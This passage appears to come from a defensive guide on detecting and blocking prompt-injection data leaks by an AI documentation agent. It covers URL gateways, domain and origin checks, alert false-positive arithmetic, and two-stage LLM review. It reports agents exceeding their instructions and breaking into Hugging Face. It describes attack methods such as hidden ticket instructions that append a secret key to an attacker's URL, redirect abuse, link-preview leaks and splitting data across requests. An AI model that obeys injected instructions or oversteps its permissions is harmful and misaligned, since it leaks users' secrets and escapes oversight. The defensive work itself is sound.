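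RovoBlast also shows why a link to a familiar domain may not be safe. The link led to Atlassian's own site, which any customer's list of trusted domains would include. According to Varonis, Rovo could carry out the whole leak in a single run, leaving a record that looks like "normal research". The attacker's domain would have stood out in a list of outgoing requests, but Rovo runs on Atlassian's servers, so its requests may never pass through a customer's gateway.

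### From raw address to registered domain

For an agent that the company runs itself, the gateway can check addresses in six steps:

1. Collect every address that the agent requests or writes.
2. Normalise it, so that different spellings of the same address match.
3. Reduce a copy of it to the registered domain, the part that somebody has to register, such as collect.example in cdn.collect.example.
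4. Compare the address and its domain with whatever the chosen tests require.
5. Allow the request, ask a person or block it.
6. If the server answers with a redirect, repeat steps 2 to 5 for the new address before following it.

If software follows the whole chain of redirects before judging the destination, it will already have sent the requests and any data in them. The same applies to a scanner that opens links to see whether they are safe.

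Addresses appear in more places than the arguments of "open URL", and in most of them something other than the agent makes the request.

| Where the address appears | What makes the request | When |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a tool call | The agent's own software | Immediately |
| A link in the agent's message | The engineer's browser | When she clicks it |
| An image in the agent's message | The chat window | As soon as it displays the message |
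| A link that the chat service previews | The chat service | As soon as the agent posts the message |
| A page the agent writes | Readers' browsers, or the wiki if it previews links | Possibly months later |

Link previews are a particular problem for agents that people use through messaging apps. A malicious link ordinarily leaks data only if somebody clicks it, but a preview makes the request automatically. PromptArmor reports that the agent OpenClaw has this weakness by default when used through Telegram. For Slack, Willison (2024) passes on a simple precaution from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is to have the program turn off previews for the messages it posts. The documentation agent's owner should do this if the agent reports to a Slack channel. The software that collects addresses should also look for ones written as plain text, since many applications turn these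 into links.

Normalising removes differences that don't affect where a request goes and exposes those that do.

| As found | After normalising | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HELP.Vendor.example/Export | help.vendor.example/Export | Capitals make no difference in a domain but may matter in a path |
| help.vendor.example/export#step2 | help.vendor.example/export | Browsers don't send the part after # to the server |
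| help.vendor.example@collect.example/x | collect.example/x | The text before @ is a user name, and the request goes to collect.example |
| vendor.example with a Cyrillic "e" | A domain containing the prefix "xn--" | Two domains that look identical become visibly different |
| collect.example/log?data=%6B%65%79 | collect.example/log?data=key | Web addresses can contain codes in place of ordinary letters |

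The gateway should also keep the original address. Deleting tracking tags, the labels that marketing software adds to a query, helps when counting pages because the tags make the same page look like many different ones. But an attacker could label the deployment key as a tracking tag, so any test for leaks has to examine the address exactly as the agent would send it.

The registered domain isn't always the last two parts of the name. Many unrelated British companies have names ending in "co.uk", so keeping only those two parts would treat them all as one. The Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain with support from Mozilla, gives the endings under which separate owners can have names. It also covers many hosting services where each customer gets a subdomain. On many file-sharing sites, though, customers share one domain and differ only in the path, so the gateway also has to compare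 the account or folder in the path.

### Testing the domain

Under the strictest test, the gateway refuses requests to any domain that is not on an allowed list. This blocks requests to an attacker's own domain, however well the attacker disguises the data in them. Lan and colleagues found that allowed-domain lists and checks on redirects worked considerably better than defences written into the agent's prompt.

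OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted domains isn't enough. Redirects can take a request from a trusted domain to an attacker's. A strict list also blocks many harmless pages, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reports a real case of the redirect problem. Researchers at the security company Oasis found that addresses of a certain form on claude.com, which Anthropic owns, forwarded visitors to any site named in the address. Google checks only the domain of an ad's link, so an attacker could have bought an ad that appeared to lead to Anthropic.

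The second objection is weaker for an agent with a narrow job. ChatGPT's users may ask about anything, but the documentation agent mostly needs the company's own sites and its suppliers' manuals. The list still needs care. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets Claude open pages, an entry for a domain automatically covers its subdomains. If a hosting service gives each customer a subdomain, allowing the service's domain allows every customer's site, including an attacker's. Developers can also allow a single path within a domain, which is safer on shared sites.

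A first-seen test needs no declared list and would have flagged collect.example in the hijacked session. It misses attacks that use a familiar domain, and an attacker can also make a new domain familiar. If an attacker sends three harmless tickets linking to collect.example in September, the domain may no longer raise an alert in October. As with spaces, the owner should keep approved domains separate from visited ones. The test's main drawback is the number of harmless domains it flags.

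### Checking for the exact address in a public index

OpenAI's alternative is to check whether the exact address was already public. If a web crawler with no access to anyone's conversations has recorded an address, it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. A crawler might have found collect.example/log, but it would not have found the same address with this company's deployment key at the end.

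Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software checks it against an independent index of public addresses. If the address is listed, the agent can open the page. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. This catches leaks on any domain, including trusted ones, without anyone having to recognise or decode the leaked information.

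OpenAI says the test doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An attacker's page can be in the index, so the agent may still open it and read a hidden instruction. The test also flags many harmless addresses, such as a page published that morning or a customer's private link to a screenshot. A company's internal sites would fail too, so they need a separate list.

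Few companies have their own web index. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes one that anyone can download, but it omits a large part of the web, so more of the harmless addresses would fail the check. Looking up each address with an online search service would be a mistake, because it would reveal any secret in the address to the service.

### Checking where the address came from

The software that runs the agent can also check whether the model composed the address or copied it. Claude's web fetch tool does this. According to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026, Claude could open an address only if it had already appeared in a user's message, in the results of an earlier search or fetch, or in the result of a tool run by the customer's own software.

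Under this rule, the hijacked documentation agent could not have sent the key. The rule would accept the attacker's plain link in the ticket, because "Read ticket" is one of the customer's own tools, but not the address with the key added, which had never appeared anywhere before the model composed it. The software makes this comparison itself, so a persuasive instruction can't create an exception.

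The rule's effect depends on which sources of addresses the tool accepts. When Anthropic released the tool, Willison (2025) was disappointed that it accepted addresses from tool results as well as from the user. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that he could obtain a user's name, home city and employer from Claude by exploiting the tool's ability to open links in pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links in fetched pages, so that the tool accepted only addresses from the user and from Claude's web search.

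The stricter version blocks more ordinary work. An agent that opens a manual's contents page can't go on to the chapter it needs unless a search returns the chapter's address or the user supplies it. The documentation agent has no web search tool, and a rule that accepted only the engineer's addresses would also block the manual link in the customer's ticket. The owner could accept ticket links to the company's own sites and ask the engineer about the rest.

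Even addresses that pass these checks can leak small amounts of data. Anthropic acknowledges this remaining risk and advises developers concerned about leaks to turn the tool off, limit the number of requests or allow only known domains. The tool doesn't limit the number of requests by default, but it rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which restricts how much data a single request can carry.

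### Looking for private data inside the address

The search that keeps known passwords and keys out of the log can also run on each address before the agent sends it. The gateway first decodes the address, then runs this search and compares the address with text the agent has read from private sources during the session. If, say, 12 consecutive characters match a wiki page, the gateway would flag a possible leak. It should ignore links the agent copied unchanged from a ticket, because they would always match the ticket's text.

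OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI refers readers to its January post for the details, so the public index seems to be at least part of how Safe Url works. Searching directly for private text is simpler and doesn't require an index.

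OpenAI argues for checking what leaves, instead of relying on filters for what comes in, because the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests. It cites an example reported in 2025, an email about a company restructuring that asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests. A filter would have to detect that the request was false, often without any information about the company, while a gateway only has to detect that an employee's name and address are being sent to an outside site.

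A direct search misses data that the agent has encoded, translated or summarised, and it can miss data sent in pieces. When Lan and colleagues divided a secret among several requests, their measure of how much leaked in a single request fell by 73%, and the attack got past simple filters. The gateway should therefore also add up the length of all paths and queries sent to each domain during a session. An agent reading a manual may request many pages, but most of their addresses will be links that it copied. Many long addresses that the agent wrote itself would be more suspicious.

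False matches are the main drawback. If the agent searches a supplier's help site for "blank export", the query contains words from the customer's ticket, but this is what the engineer would want. Ignoring short matches and common words removes many of these alerts, but it also lets through short secrets such as a four-digit code.

### The same six requests under each test

The table applies all five tests to requests the documentation agent might make. The allowed list includes the company's own sites and one file-sharing site. The two domain tests check only the first address in a redirect, as they would if set up carelessly, and the origin test accepts only addresses the engineer supplied.

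| Request | Allowed domain | First-seen domain | Public index | Origin | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product manual, linked in the ticket | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| New supplier's help page, supplied by the engineer | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Customer's private screenshot on the file-sharing site, linked in the ticket | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag | Pass |
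| Attacker's public page, linked in the ticket | Flag | Flag | Pass if indexed | Flag | Pass |
| Attacker's address with the key added | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag unless encoded |
| Familiar site that redirects to the attacker, with the key added | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag unless encoded |
| Main cost | Maintaining the list | Harmless alerts | Obtaining an index | Refusing useful links | False matches |

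Only the index and origin tests flag both leaks of the key without having to detect the key itself. The origin test is the better choice for a small company because the runtime already has the session text and needs no outside data. But if the test accepted any link in a ticket, it would let the agent open the attacker's page. The owner also needs a domain test to flag that page, and should apply it to every address in a redirect chain.

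### How many new domains to expect

Whether a first-seen alert is practical depends on how often ordinary work leads to a new domain. Suppose the first 25 working days of the documentation agent's log contain 5,000 requests to 400 domains, and 150 of those domains appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next request will go to a domain not yet in the log:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / N = 150 / 5,000 = 3%

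where N₁ is the number of domains that appear exactly once and N is the total number of requests. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in "The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters", and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Good's title refers to species because a biologist who catches animals has the same problem of estimating how likely the next one is to belong to a species not caught before.

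The formula works because, if requests arrive in no particular order, each of the 5,000 requests in the log is equally likely to have come last. The last request went to a new domain only if no other request in the log went there, which is true of 150 requests. The chance that the last request went to a new domain is therefore 150 in 5,000.

The 3% is the rate of first visits to a domain at the end of the 25 days, when the list already has 400 entries. Dividing the log's 400 first visits by its 5,000 requests gives 8%, or 16 a day, which is too high because many of those visits came in the first few days, when almost every domain was new.

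At 200 requests a day, 3% means about six new domains a day, or 30 in a working week. Someone could look through six domains in a few minutes, but a separate alert for each would be poor evidence of an attack. If the agent is compromised on one day in 50, and the attacker uses one new domain, the owner will receive about 300 harmless alerts for each real one. If the owner used an allowed-domain list and approved all 400 domains, the gateway would still refuse about six requests a day.

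Flagging every new exact address would produce far more alerts. If 3,000 of the addresses in the same log appear only once, the estimated chance that the next address is new is 3,000 / 5,000, or 60%, which would mean 120 alerts a day. Nearly all of these addresses would be harmless, because pages have their own addresses, searches put their words in the query, and many sites add a code that changes with each visit. This isn't a problem for OpenAI's test, which is whether an address is already public. A well-known page would be in the index even if the agent had never opened it.

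The estimate assumes that requests are independent, but requests come in groups. If one session opens four pages on a new domain, that domain appears four times and isn't counted among the 150, even though it was just as new to the agent. Counting by session largely corrects this. Suppose the 25 days contain 300 sessions, and 180 domains appear in only one session. Dividing 180 by 300 gives 0.6 new domains per session, or about seven a day at 12 sessions a day.

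The owner can check either figure against the second half of the 50-day log. If the work hasn't changed, the first estimate implies somewhat fewer than 150 new domains in the next 5,000 requests, since each new domain joins the list once the agent visits it. A much higher number could mean that the company has started using a new supplier or that the agent has been following links it shouldn't.

### Allowing, asking and blocking

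The gateway's response should depend on what a request could do. If an address contains a known password or key, the gateway should block the request and pause the session, because there is rarely a good reason to put one in a web address. It should also block any address that the agent composed itself on a domain outside the allowed list. The agent can report that it couldn't open the page, and the engineer can open it herself if she needs it.

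When the engineer supplies an address with a new domain, logging it is enough. If the address comes from a customer's ticket, more caution is needed because the page could contain a hidden instruction. A separate program with no access to the wiki or to any secrets can open the page and return only the text. Lan and colleagues recommend this general approach, which they call capability isolation. A hidden instruction could still make that program send requests, but they would contain nothing from the wiki. The returned text could also mislead the documentation agent, so the checks on the agent's own requests have to stay in place.

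If the gateway asks the engineer for a decision, it should show her the registered domain and the exact data the request would send. A bare "open this link?" prompt gives her no basis for refusing. The questions also have to be few. Several engineers can handle six a day between them, but at 120 a day they would soon approve everything. Nobody is available to answer during a scheduled run at night, so the gateway should refuse the request and leave the page for someone to review in the morning.

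Links in the pages the agent writes need a different response, because readers' browsers will make the requests later. The wiki can hold a page that links to a new domain until someone approves it, or publish the address as plain text that readers can't click. Images are simpler to handle, because the documentation agent has little need to show pictures from other companies' sites. The wiki can block all images from outside the company's domains, so that readers' browsers never request the attacker's image, even if the check on the page missed it.

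## Keeping false alarms to a number people can check

Six new-domain alerts a day from one agent are manageable, but a company may run hundreds of agents, and every page limit, space list and domain test adds more false alarms. When people receive more alerts than they can check, they stop reading them carefully and can miss a real one.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a large company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, as many as about 830 copies of the documentation agent would produce. One session in 100,000 is compromised. A detector raises an alert on 90% of compromised sessions and on only 1% of harmless ones, which sounds good. Four steps show what the staff would receive:

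1. At one in 100,000, the 10,000 sessions include 0.1 compromised sessions a day, or one every ten days.
2. The detector catches 90% of these, so it raises 0.09 true alerts a day, or one every 11 days.
3. Nearly all of the 10,000 sessions are harmless, and 1% of them raise an alert, which makes about 100 false alerts a day.
4. Precision is therefore 0.09 / 100.09, or about 0.09%.

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after its effect is seen. The same steps with shares of sessions instead of counts give Abbasi and colleagues' formula for precision.

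The next table repeats the calculation for lower false positive rates, assuming that each false alert takes 15 minutes to check.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | False alerts per true alert | Time spent on them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,111 | 278 hours | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 111 | 28 hours | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 11 | 3 hours | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 17 minutes | 47% |

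Catching more attacks hardly changes these figures. A detector that caught every attack would raise precision in the first row from 0.09% to 0.10%. The attack rate matters much more, and few companies know theirs. If attackers hijacked one session in 1,000, precision would be 8% even with a false positive rate of 1%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson explained how the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it, applies to computer security. His first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

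Axelsson then imagines a small network that produces a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, and he treats every ten records as one event. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He concludes that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. He found only one study of anomaly detectors, and their false alarm rates were at least ten times too high.

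We know less about how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of people who run power stations and factories suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm if half of its warnings were false. By that standard, even the last row of the table has too many false alarms. The standard seems too strict for serious attacks, since three hours of checking is worthwhile if it reveals that someone is stealing customer data. But users do bypass systems that waste their time, so when OpenAI built an AI reviewer for its programmers' code, it accepted that the reviewer would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false warnings.

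A false positive rate means little without its unit. For the documentation agent, a 1% rate produces one false alert every eight working days if it is measured per session, but two a day if it is measured per web request. The rate also has to cover all the alerts together. If the large company used ten independent alerts, each with a 1% false positive rate per session, about 9.6% of harmless sessions would trigger at least one, or 960 sessions a day.

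Very low false-alert rates are also hard to verify. By the rule of three, the owner needs 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alert to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. The large company runs that many in three days, but the documentation agent would take ten years. The owner of a single agent can manage with a much higher rate, because one false alert every eight days is easy to check.

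### Combining weak signs

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is costly when real intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Another way to avoid both extremes is to record weak signs without alerting anyone, then raise an alert when several appear in the same session.

Odds make it easy to combine signs. The odds of compromise are the probability that a session is compromised divided by the probability that it isn't. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of compromised sessions with the sign divided by the share of harmless sessions with it. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

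new odds = old odds × ratio of the first sign × ratio of the second sign

Suppose a burst of new pages appears in 50% of compromised sessions and 1% of harmless ones, a ratio of 50. (The documentation agent reaches its limit of 30 pages on about 1% of normal days.) Suppose also that a request to a new domain appears in 40% of compromised sessions and 2% of harmless ones, a ratio of 20. The burst raises the odds of compromise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the new domain raises them to 1 in 100. A ratio of 20 is realistic only for agents that seldom leave the company's own sites. The documentation agent visits about six new domains a day in 12 sessions, or one for every two sessions, so a new domain is much weaker evidence for that agent.

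At 10,000 sessions a day, an alert that required both signs would raise about two false alarms a day. It would also miss the 80% of compromised sessions that did not have both signs. The company would still need separate alerts for any sign strong enough on its own, such as a password in a web address.

A product launch breaks the assumption of independence. The agents write many pages about the new product and, as they do, open the sites of new partners and suppliers. Suppose launches cause half of the harmless bursts and every launch session also visits a new domain. About 0.5% of harmless sessions then have both signs, 25 times as many as independence would predict. The ratio for the pair is 20% divided by 0.5%, or 40, lower than the 50 for the burst alone. The odds reach only 1 in 2,500, and staff receive 50 false alerts a day instead of two. A new domain is now slight evidence that a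 burst is harmless, because it accompanies half of the harmless bursts but only 40% of the malicious ones.

The assumption can also be wrong for compromised sessions. If one hidden instruction typically causes both the burst and the web request, more than 20% of compromised sessions will have both signs, and the pair will be stronger evidence than the multiplication indicates.

The owner can check whether the two signs are independent in harmless sessions by counting the sessions that have both. Ten days of logs contain 100,000 sessions, and about 20 should have both signs if the signs are independent. If 500 do, the owner should use that count to calculate a ratio for the pair, separately for launch weeks. Checking independence in malicious sessions is harder because few companies have recorded enough attacks.

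*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests ways of combining signs of compromise in a simulation of a large technology company's network. The simulation covers people, devices and services, not AI agents in particular, but its staff face the same problem of too many alerts. Canale sorts the alerts by score and measures how many attacks staff would find before seeing ten false positives that day. This limit changes how the methods rank. Rules that matched single events against known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks, but with 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found 1%.

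A better method keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. Each new sign raises the score:

r = 1 − (1 − previous r) × (1 − w)

where w is the weight of the sign. A sign with a weight of 0.5 raises a risk of 0.4 to 0.7, which is Canale's threshold for an alert. The score halves every six hours if nothing else happens. This formula also treats the signs as independent, but a sign that appears often has a low weight. Under the stronger of two discounts that Canale tried, a sign that fires 90 times a day has a tenth of the weight it would have if it almost never fired. Both versions found 62% of the attacks overall, but the stronger discount reduced false positives from 290 a day to 30. Within the budget of ten, it found 49% of the attacks instead of 10%.

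Exceptions also reduce false alarms. Canale's software learned which rules regularly fired on harmless activity and silenced them for the people or machines concerned. This cut one set of rules from 4,310 false positives a day to 62, while the share of attacks detected fell from 69% to 60%. For attack types that were not used to develop the rules, detection fell by two-thirds. An exception that silences alerts about the documentation agent's bursts in release weeks could likewise hide a new kind of attack in those weeks.

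Canale's results are best cases, because every system in the simulation keeps complete logs that are easy to join. On real login records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the methods found the activity of a test team of attackers within the budget only once. In the simulation, making the network ten times as large halved the share of attacks that staff could find within the same budget. A growing company therefore has to rank alerts better or hire more people to read them.

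### The order of events

Reading untrusted content, fetching private data and making a request to an outside site are better evidence of a leak when an agent does them in that order. A hidden instruction can only affect what the agent does after reading it, and a request can only carry data that the agent already has. Of the six possible orders, only this one allows a hidden instruction to cause both the fetch and the request that leaks the data. If harmless sessions contained all six orders equally often, a rule that required this one would avoid five-sixths of the false alarms without missing any of these leaks.

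The documentation agent benefits less because it always starts by reading a ticket. In 25 of the 100 sessions used for its sequence baseline, it reads a ticket, searches the wiki and then opens a web address, which is exactly the dangerous order. An alert on that order would go off about three times a day. Each event needs a narrower definition:

- The untrusted content comes from outside the company.
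- The private data is a credential or comes from a restricted page.
- The request goes to an outside domain, and its address doesn't appear in the ticket or the engineer's message.

The hijacked session meets all three conditions, while an ordinary session about blank exports would normally meet only the first.

Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe a similar alert at Datadog in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*. The alert fires when a prompt looks like an attempt to steal data and a tool returns sensitive output in the same session. They limited it to credentials and certain kinds of personal data, because ordinary email addresses appear in plenty of routine work. They stress that this sequence doesn't prove any data left. To show that it did, an investigator needs a later event, such as a network request or an answer that contains the data. Datadog sells the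 monitoring software involved, and the article gives no false positive rate.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for looking at whole sessions, because a series of individually acceptable steps can still produce a result that nobody would approve. After its own long-running agents behaved in unwanted ways, the company added a monitor that reads the session as it runs and can pause it. The user then examines the session and lets it continue if the alarm was false.

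### Two-stage review

Fixed sequences can't cover every way an agent might misuse its tools, and people take too long to read whole sessions. In two-stage review, statistical checks that need little compute run on every session and select a small share of them. A language model then reads the selected sessions, closes those it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to people with an explanation.

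In the example of 10,000 sessions, the first stage would select about 100 a day. Suppose the model closes 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 90% of the attacks. People would then receive about one false alert a day, and precision would rise from 0.09% to 7.5%. The two stages together would detect 81% of attacks, compared with 90% for the first stage alone. These figures assume that the model uses evidence the first stage didn't. If it relies on the same burst of 40 pages, it will keep the harmless launch sessions and remove few false alerts.

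Unlike a filter that only matches patterns, the model can compare actions with the purpose of the task. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 9,429 sessions of coding agents, which they generated from 127 kinds of incident. They marked the step where each harmful session first went wrong. A filter with 847 patterns detected 86% of the harmful sessions, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of its detections came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, about the same as random timing would give. A detector that judged the meaning of the steps made 89% of its detections within that range. No method they tested combined high detection, few false positives and good timing.

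A simple detector can be a better first stage than a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looks for sessions in which an agent reports success although it has failed. If people read the 10% of sessions that each detector ranks as most suspicious, a small detector based on word statistics finds 72% of these cases, while the best language model finds 13%. The small detector is also far faster. Even so, half of the sessions it selects are false alarms. By these figures, about 7% of all sessions contain a false report of success. Attacks are much rarer, so if the same detector looked for attacks, far fewer than half of the sessions it selected would be real ones. Companies also have fewer examples of attacks to train it on.

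The main danger of the second stage is that it can dismiss real attacks. In Canale's results, the language model removed 90% of the false positives, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks it received. At those rates, the large company would have ten false alerts a day and would detect only 50% to 62% of attacks. A person checking the queue can't recover the missed attacks, because their alerts are no longer in it.

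Canale uses fixed rules to limit which alerts the model may close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to people. The model can close any other alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, the system kept 61% of the attacks at 5.8 false positives a day, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks it was allowed to close. In three further periods, the system kept 57%, and the model wrongly closed four attacks. The system found only 17% of attacks whose types were left out of the tuning. The rules protect against the model's mistakes but can't recover an attack that the first stage ranks too low.

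### Google's catalogue example

Google offers two-stage review as a product called Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical models and small machine-learning models select unusual sessions, and a language model then reviews them and produces a verdict with an explanation. A third layer can examine individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

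Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent keeps calling its "list inventory" tool, starting 100 items further on each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. It causes no errors and breaks no explicit rule. The first layer selects the session because it contains many repetitive calls. The second reads the exchange and identifies the pattern as systematic scraping, the automated copying of a whole collection. The resulting alert is rated critical, with a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting how often this user can call the tool.

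Google Cloud defines that 95% confidence score as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly, but an anomaly can be harmless. An employee who needs the full catalogue for a stocktake would leave the same calls in the log as a competitor copying it. A model that reads only the trace may correctly detect that the agent copied the catalogue without being able to determine whether the user had permission. Google's overview doesn't give a false alarm rate for the detector.

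### Snowflake's 610 sessions

A test by Snowflake, a cloud data company, shows how much permission matters. Snowflake's detector looks mainly for people who use agents for unauthorised hacking, so it isn't a general detector of compromise. The company ran it on a fixed set of internal data, and reviewers examined 610 sessions it flagged.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
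| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if every unresolved case were real. At 15 minutes per session, the review would take more than 150 hours, or about seven hours for each confirmed case. The confirmed cases included misuse by users, as well as agents that went beyond their instructions. Some of the actions had been blocked. Snowflake doesn't report whether any of the confirmed cases involved prompt injection.

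Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. The detecting model's confidence poorly predicted which cases were real. Reviewers had to find out who had set the goal, what that person was allowed to do and whether the action had any effect.

Snowflake reported these figures about its own product, though it would have little reason to exaggerate a false alarm rate of 92%. The company says the figures don't measure accuracy in everyday use, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a cautious standard. The test also can't measure how many attacks the detector missed, because it had flagged all 610 sessions.

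In further trials, Snowflake used two stages and gave the second model more context, including the user's role and the limits of any authorised testing. The first trial covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's defences. The system found potentially risky activity by every tester but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. The second trial covered about 12,000 sessions by ordinary engineers, and the system flagged three people. One alert was correct, because an agent had stopped a process for everyone who used a shared workspace. The other two people were developers whose work resembled a network scan.

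The improvement is large, but three flagged people are too few to estimate precision. The trial with the testers also shows a weakness in relying on context, because a tester's authorisation might make an attack look legitimate if someone hijacked the tester's agent. The context should therefore be as specific as possible, such as permission to test two named servers this week. For the documentation agent, useful context includes the engineer's request, the release calendar and the list of approved spaces.

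Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 internal sessions a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36 a day. Snowflake also cites 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because a detector at the large company that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI's coding agents normally work in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which they can read files, edit a given folder and run local commands. Actions beyond these limits used to need a person's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent now decides whether to allow them, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

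OpenAI illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so the reviewing agent checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so people had to deal with three cases instead of 720. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the seven denials were justified, but an unjustified one does little harm if the agent can find another way. A company can tolerate more false alarms when the first response is automatic and easy to reverse.

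Under the previous arrangement, people received so many requests that some approved commands without understanding them. A sizable minority told the software to allow every command that began with "python", which can start almost any program.

OpenAI measured detection on artificial cases because real attacks are too rare in its records. The reviewer denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test also included deletions and tampering, this fell to 90.2%, mostly because the reviewer classified the additional cases as too minor to block. It denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far on its own. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, that it has no access to what happens inside the sandbox, and that a harmful request can look harmless.

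OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system for training runs, evaluations and some other uses of its most capable models. The first stage examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which read the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. A likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts several teams at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Other companies can copy that rule, but a customer who uses a model through its maker's service usually can't inspect the model's internal activity.

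### Cost, delay, privacy and error

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That much may be reasonable for models that could attack other systems, but it is harder to justify for agents that work on help pages. If the large company's second stage reads only 1% of sessions, it will use a small fraction of the computing power that the agents use. The documentation agent runs only 12 sessions a day, so its owner could have a model read all of them and skip the first stage.

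Speed matters most when the agent has to wait for the check to finish. In Advani's comparison, a small detector took 32 milliseconds, while language models took 556 to 734 milliseconds. At 200 web requests a day, the slower check would add about two minutes of waiting a day, so even the documentation agent could use it before every request. In Canale's tests, a language model took between 0.9 and 6 seconds to judge an alert, so it could read the large company's 100 selected sessions in ten minutes or less.

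A review after the session takes longer to have any effect. Google's detector runs outside the agent's live path, so it doesn't delay the request it analyses. A customer can use its findings to block later tool calls, but the first request will already have gone out. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The hijacked documentation agent can send the deployment key in less than a second, so the gateway still has to block passwords and keys itself. The review is more useful for finding the page in Team Docs before many employees read it.

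Privacy is a larger obstacle. A model can't judge whether a search for "deployment key" fits the ticket without seeing both. Google requires its customers to record the full text of prompts and responses. Snowflake removes access keys and user identities before its models read a session, and it uses substitute names that stay the same within the session. A model could then see that "secret 1" appeared in a wiki page and later in a web address, without learning the secret. If Snowflake's software still finds sensitive data, it stops the review of that session. Such sessions need another form of review, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the model by including personal data in the ticket.

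The reviewing model also reads any hostile text in the session, so it should have no tools and no permission to act. Ordinary software should check its output and accept only a verdict in a fixed format. Levine and colleagues note that Datadog's reviewing models can't call tools, although text in a conversation could still influence their scores. This influence is another reason to send the highest-risk alerts to people, whatever the model concludes.

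The model checking a session may time out, return an unreadable answer or receive only part of a long session. Snowflake records these as failures instead of counting the session as harmless, and retries where possible. It sends long sessions to the model in overlapping parts, so a hidden instruction is less likely to be separated from its effect.

The hardest error to measure is the model closing a session that is an attack, because a sample of closed sessions will rarely include one. In the example where the model keeps 90% of the attacks, only about one closed session in 11,000 is an attack. Someone who read ten closed sessions every working day would find an attack about every four years, so the owner has to plant test attacks to measure how many the model misses.

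## Testing the alerts and responding to them

A drill uses harmless events to test whether the alerts work, so the owner doesn't have to wait for a real attack to find out. It also tests the people who receive the alerts, because a correct alert that nobody opens doesn't protect the wiki.

### Replaying old logs

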